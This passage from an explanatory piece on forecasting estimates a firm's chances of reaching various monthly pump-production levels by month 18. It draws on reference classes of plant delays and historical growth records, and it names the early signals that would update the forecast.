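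The forecaster chooses two reference classes, project delays and past growth in output. Plant B could take 38% longer than planned and still reach full output by month 18. About 66% of buildings stayed within that limit, an estimate interpolated between the median and the 80% figure in the table of delays. The figures for the other project types are between 63% and 70%, so the choice of project type hardly matters. The forecaster might lower the estimate because opening a plant is easier than reaching full output, and raise it because Plant B copies a line that already works. If these adjustments cancel out, the firm has about a 65% chance of making at least 50,000 pumps in month 18.

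To reach 100,000, Plant C would have to open on time, as about 40% of buildings did. The forecaster then gives the new machines a 40% chance of reaching full output on schedule, the second motor supplier a 70% chance of being ready and Plant B a 90% chance of keeping up if everything else has gone well. The result is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 10\%.$$

The last three numbers are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably get 5% or 20%.

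Growth records from the earlier cases provide a check on forecasts. They come from expansions known for their speed, so they help show how fast capacity can grow but not how often it grows that fast.

| Pumps in month 18 | Growth needed | Similar record | Chance, from the plants | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30,000 | 2.1-fold a year | TSMC's packaging, 2023–2025: about 2.2-fold | 80% | 75% |
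| At least 50,000 | 2.9-fold | US wartime fighter aircraft: 2.8-fold | 65% | 50% |
| At least 75,000 | 3.8-fold | Humanoid robot shipments to 2026: almost fourfold | 17% | 12% |
| At least 100,000 | 4.6-fold | US wartime tanks and synthetic rubber: 4.5- and 4.7-fold | 10% | 5% |

The forecaster lowers every estimate because the firm would have to match some of the fastest expansions on record, and it cannot claim materials ahead of other companies as wartime factories could. The median forecast is 50,000 pumps in month 18, with an 80% range of about 18,000 to 82,000. If output rose steadily to 50,000, customers would get about 540,000 pumps over the 18 months, compared with 990,000 if it rose steadily to the promised rate.

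The firm has a better chance of reaching 100,000 late. If it went ahead with a plant like C, the plant would be open by month 30 in about 80% of cases. Multiplying that by a 70% chance that the firm goes ahead and an 80% chance that the machines and motors are ready by then gives about a 45% chance of reaching 100,000 by month 30.

The earliest useful sign is the order for Plant C's machines. If the firm places it only in month 3, the machines will arrive in month 12, and even under its plan the firm will not reach full output before month 20. The forecaster gives the firm an even chance of ordering in time. If it does, the chance of 100,000 pumps in month 18 rises from 5% to about 10%, and if it doesn't, it falls close to zero.

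The next evidence will come from Plant B's output in month 12. The chance of at least 50,000 pumps in month 18 should rise from 50% to about 85% if the plant is making 25,000 a month by then, and fall to about 15% if it is still making none.
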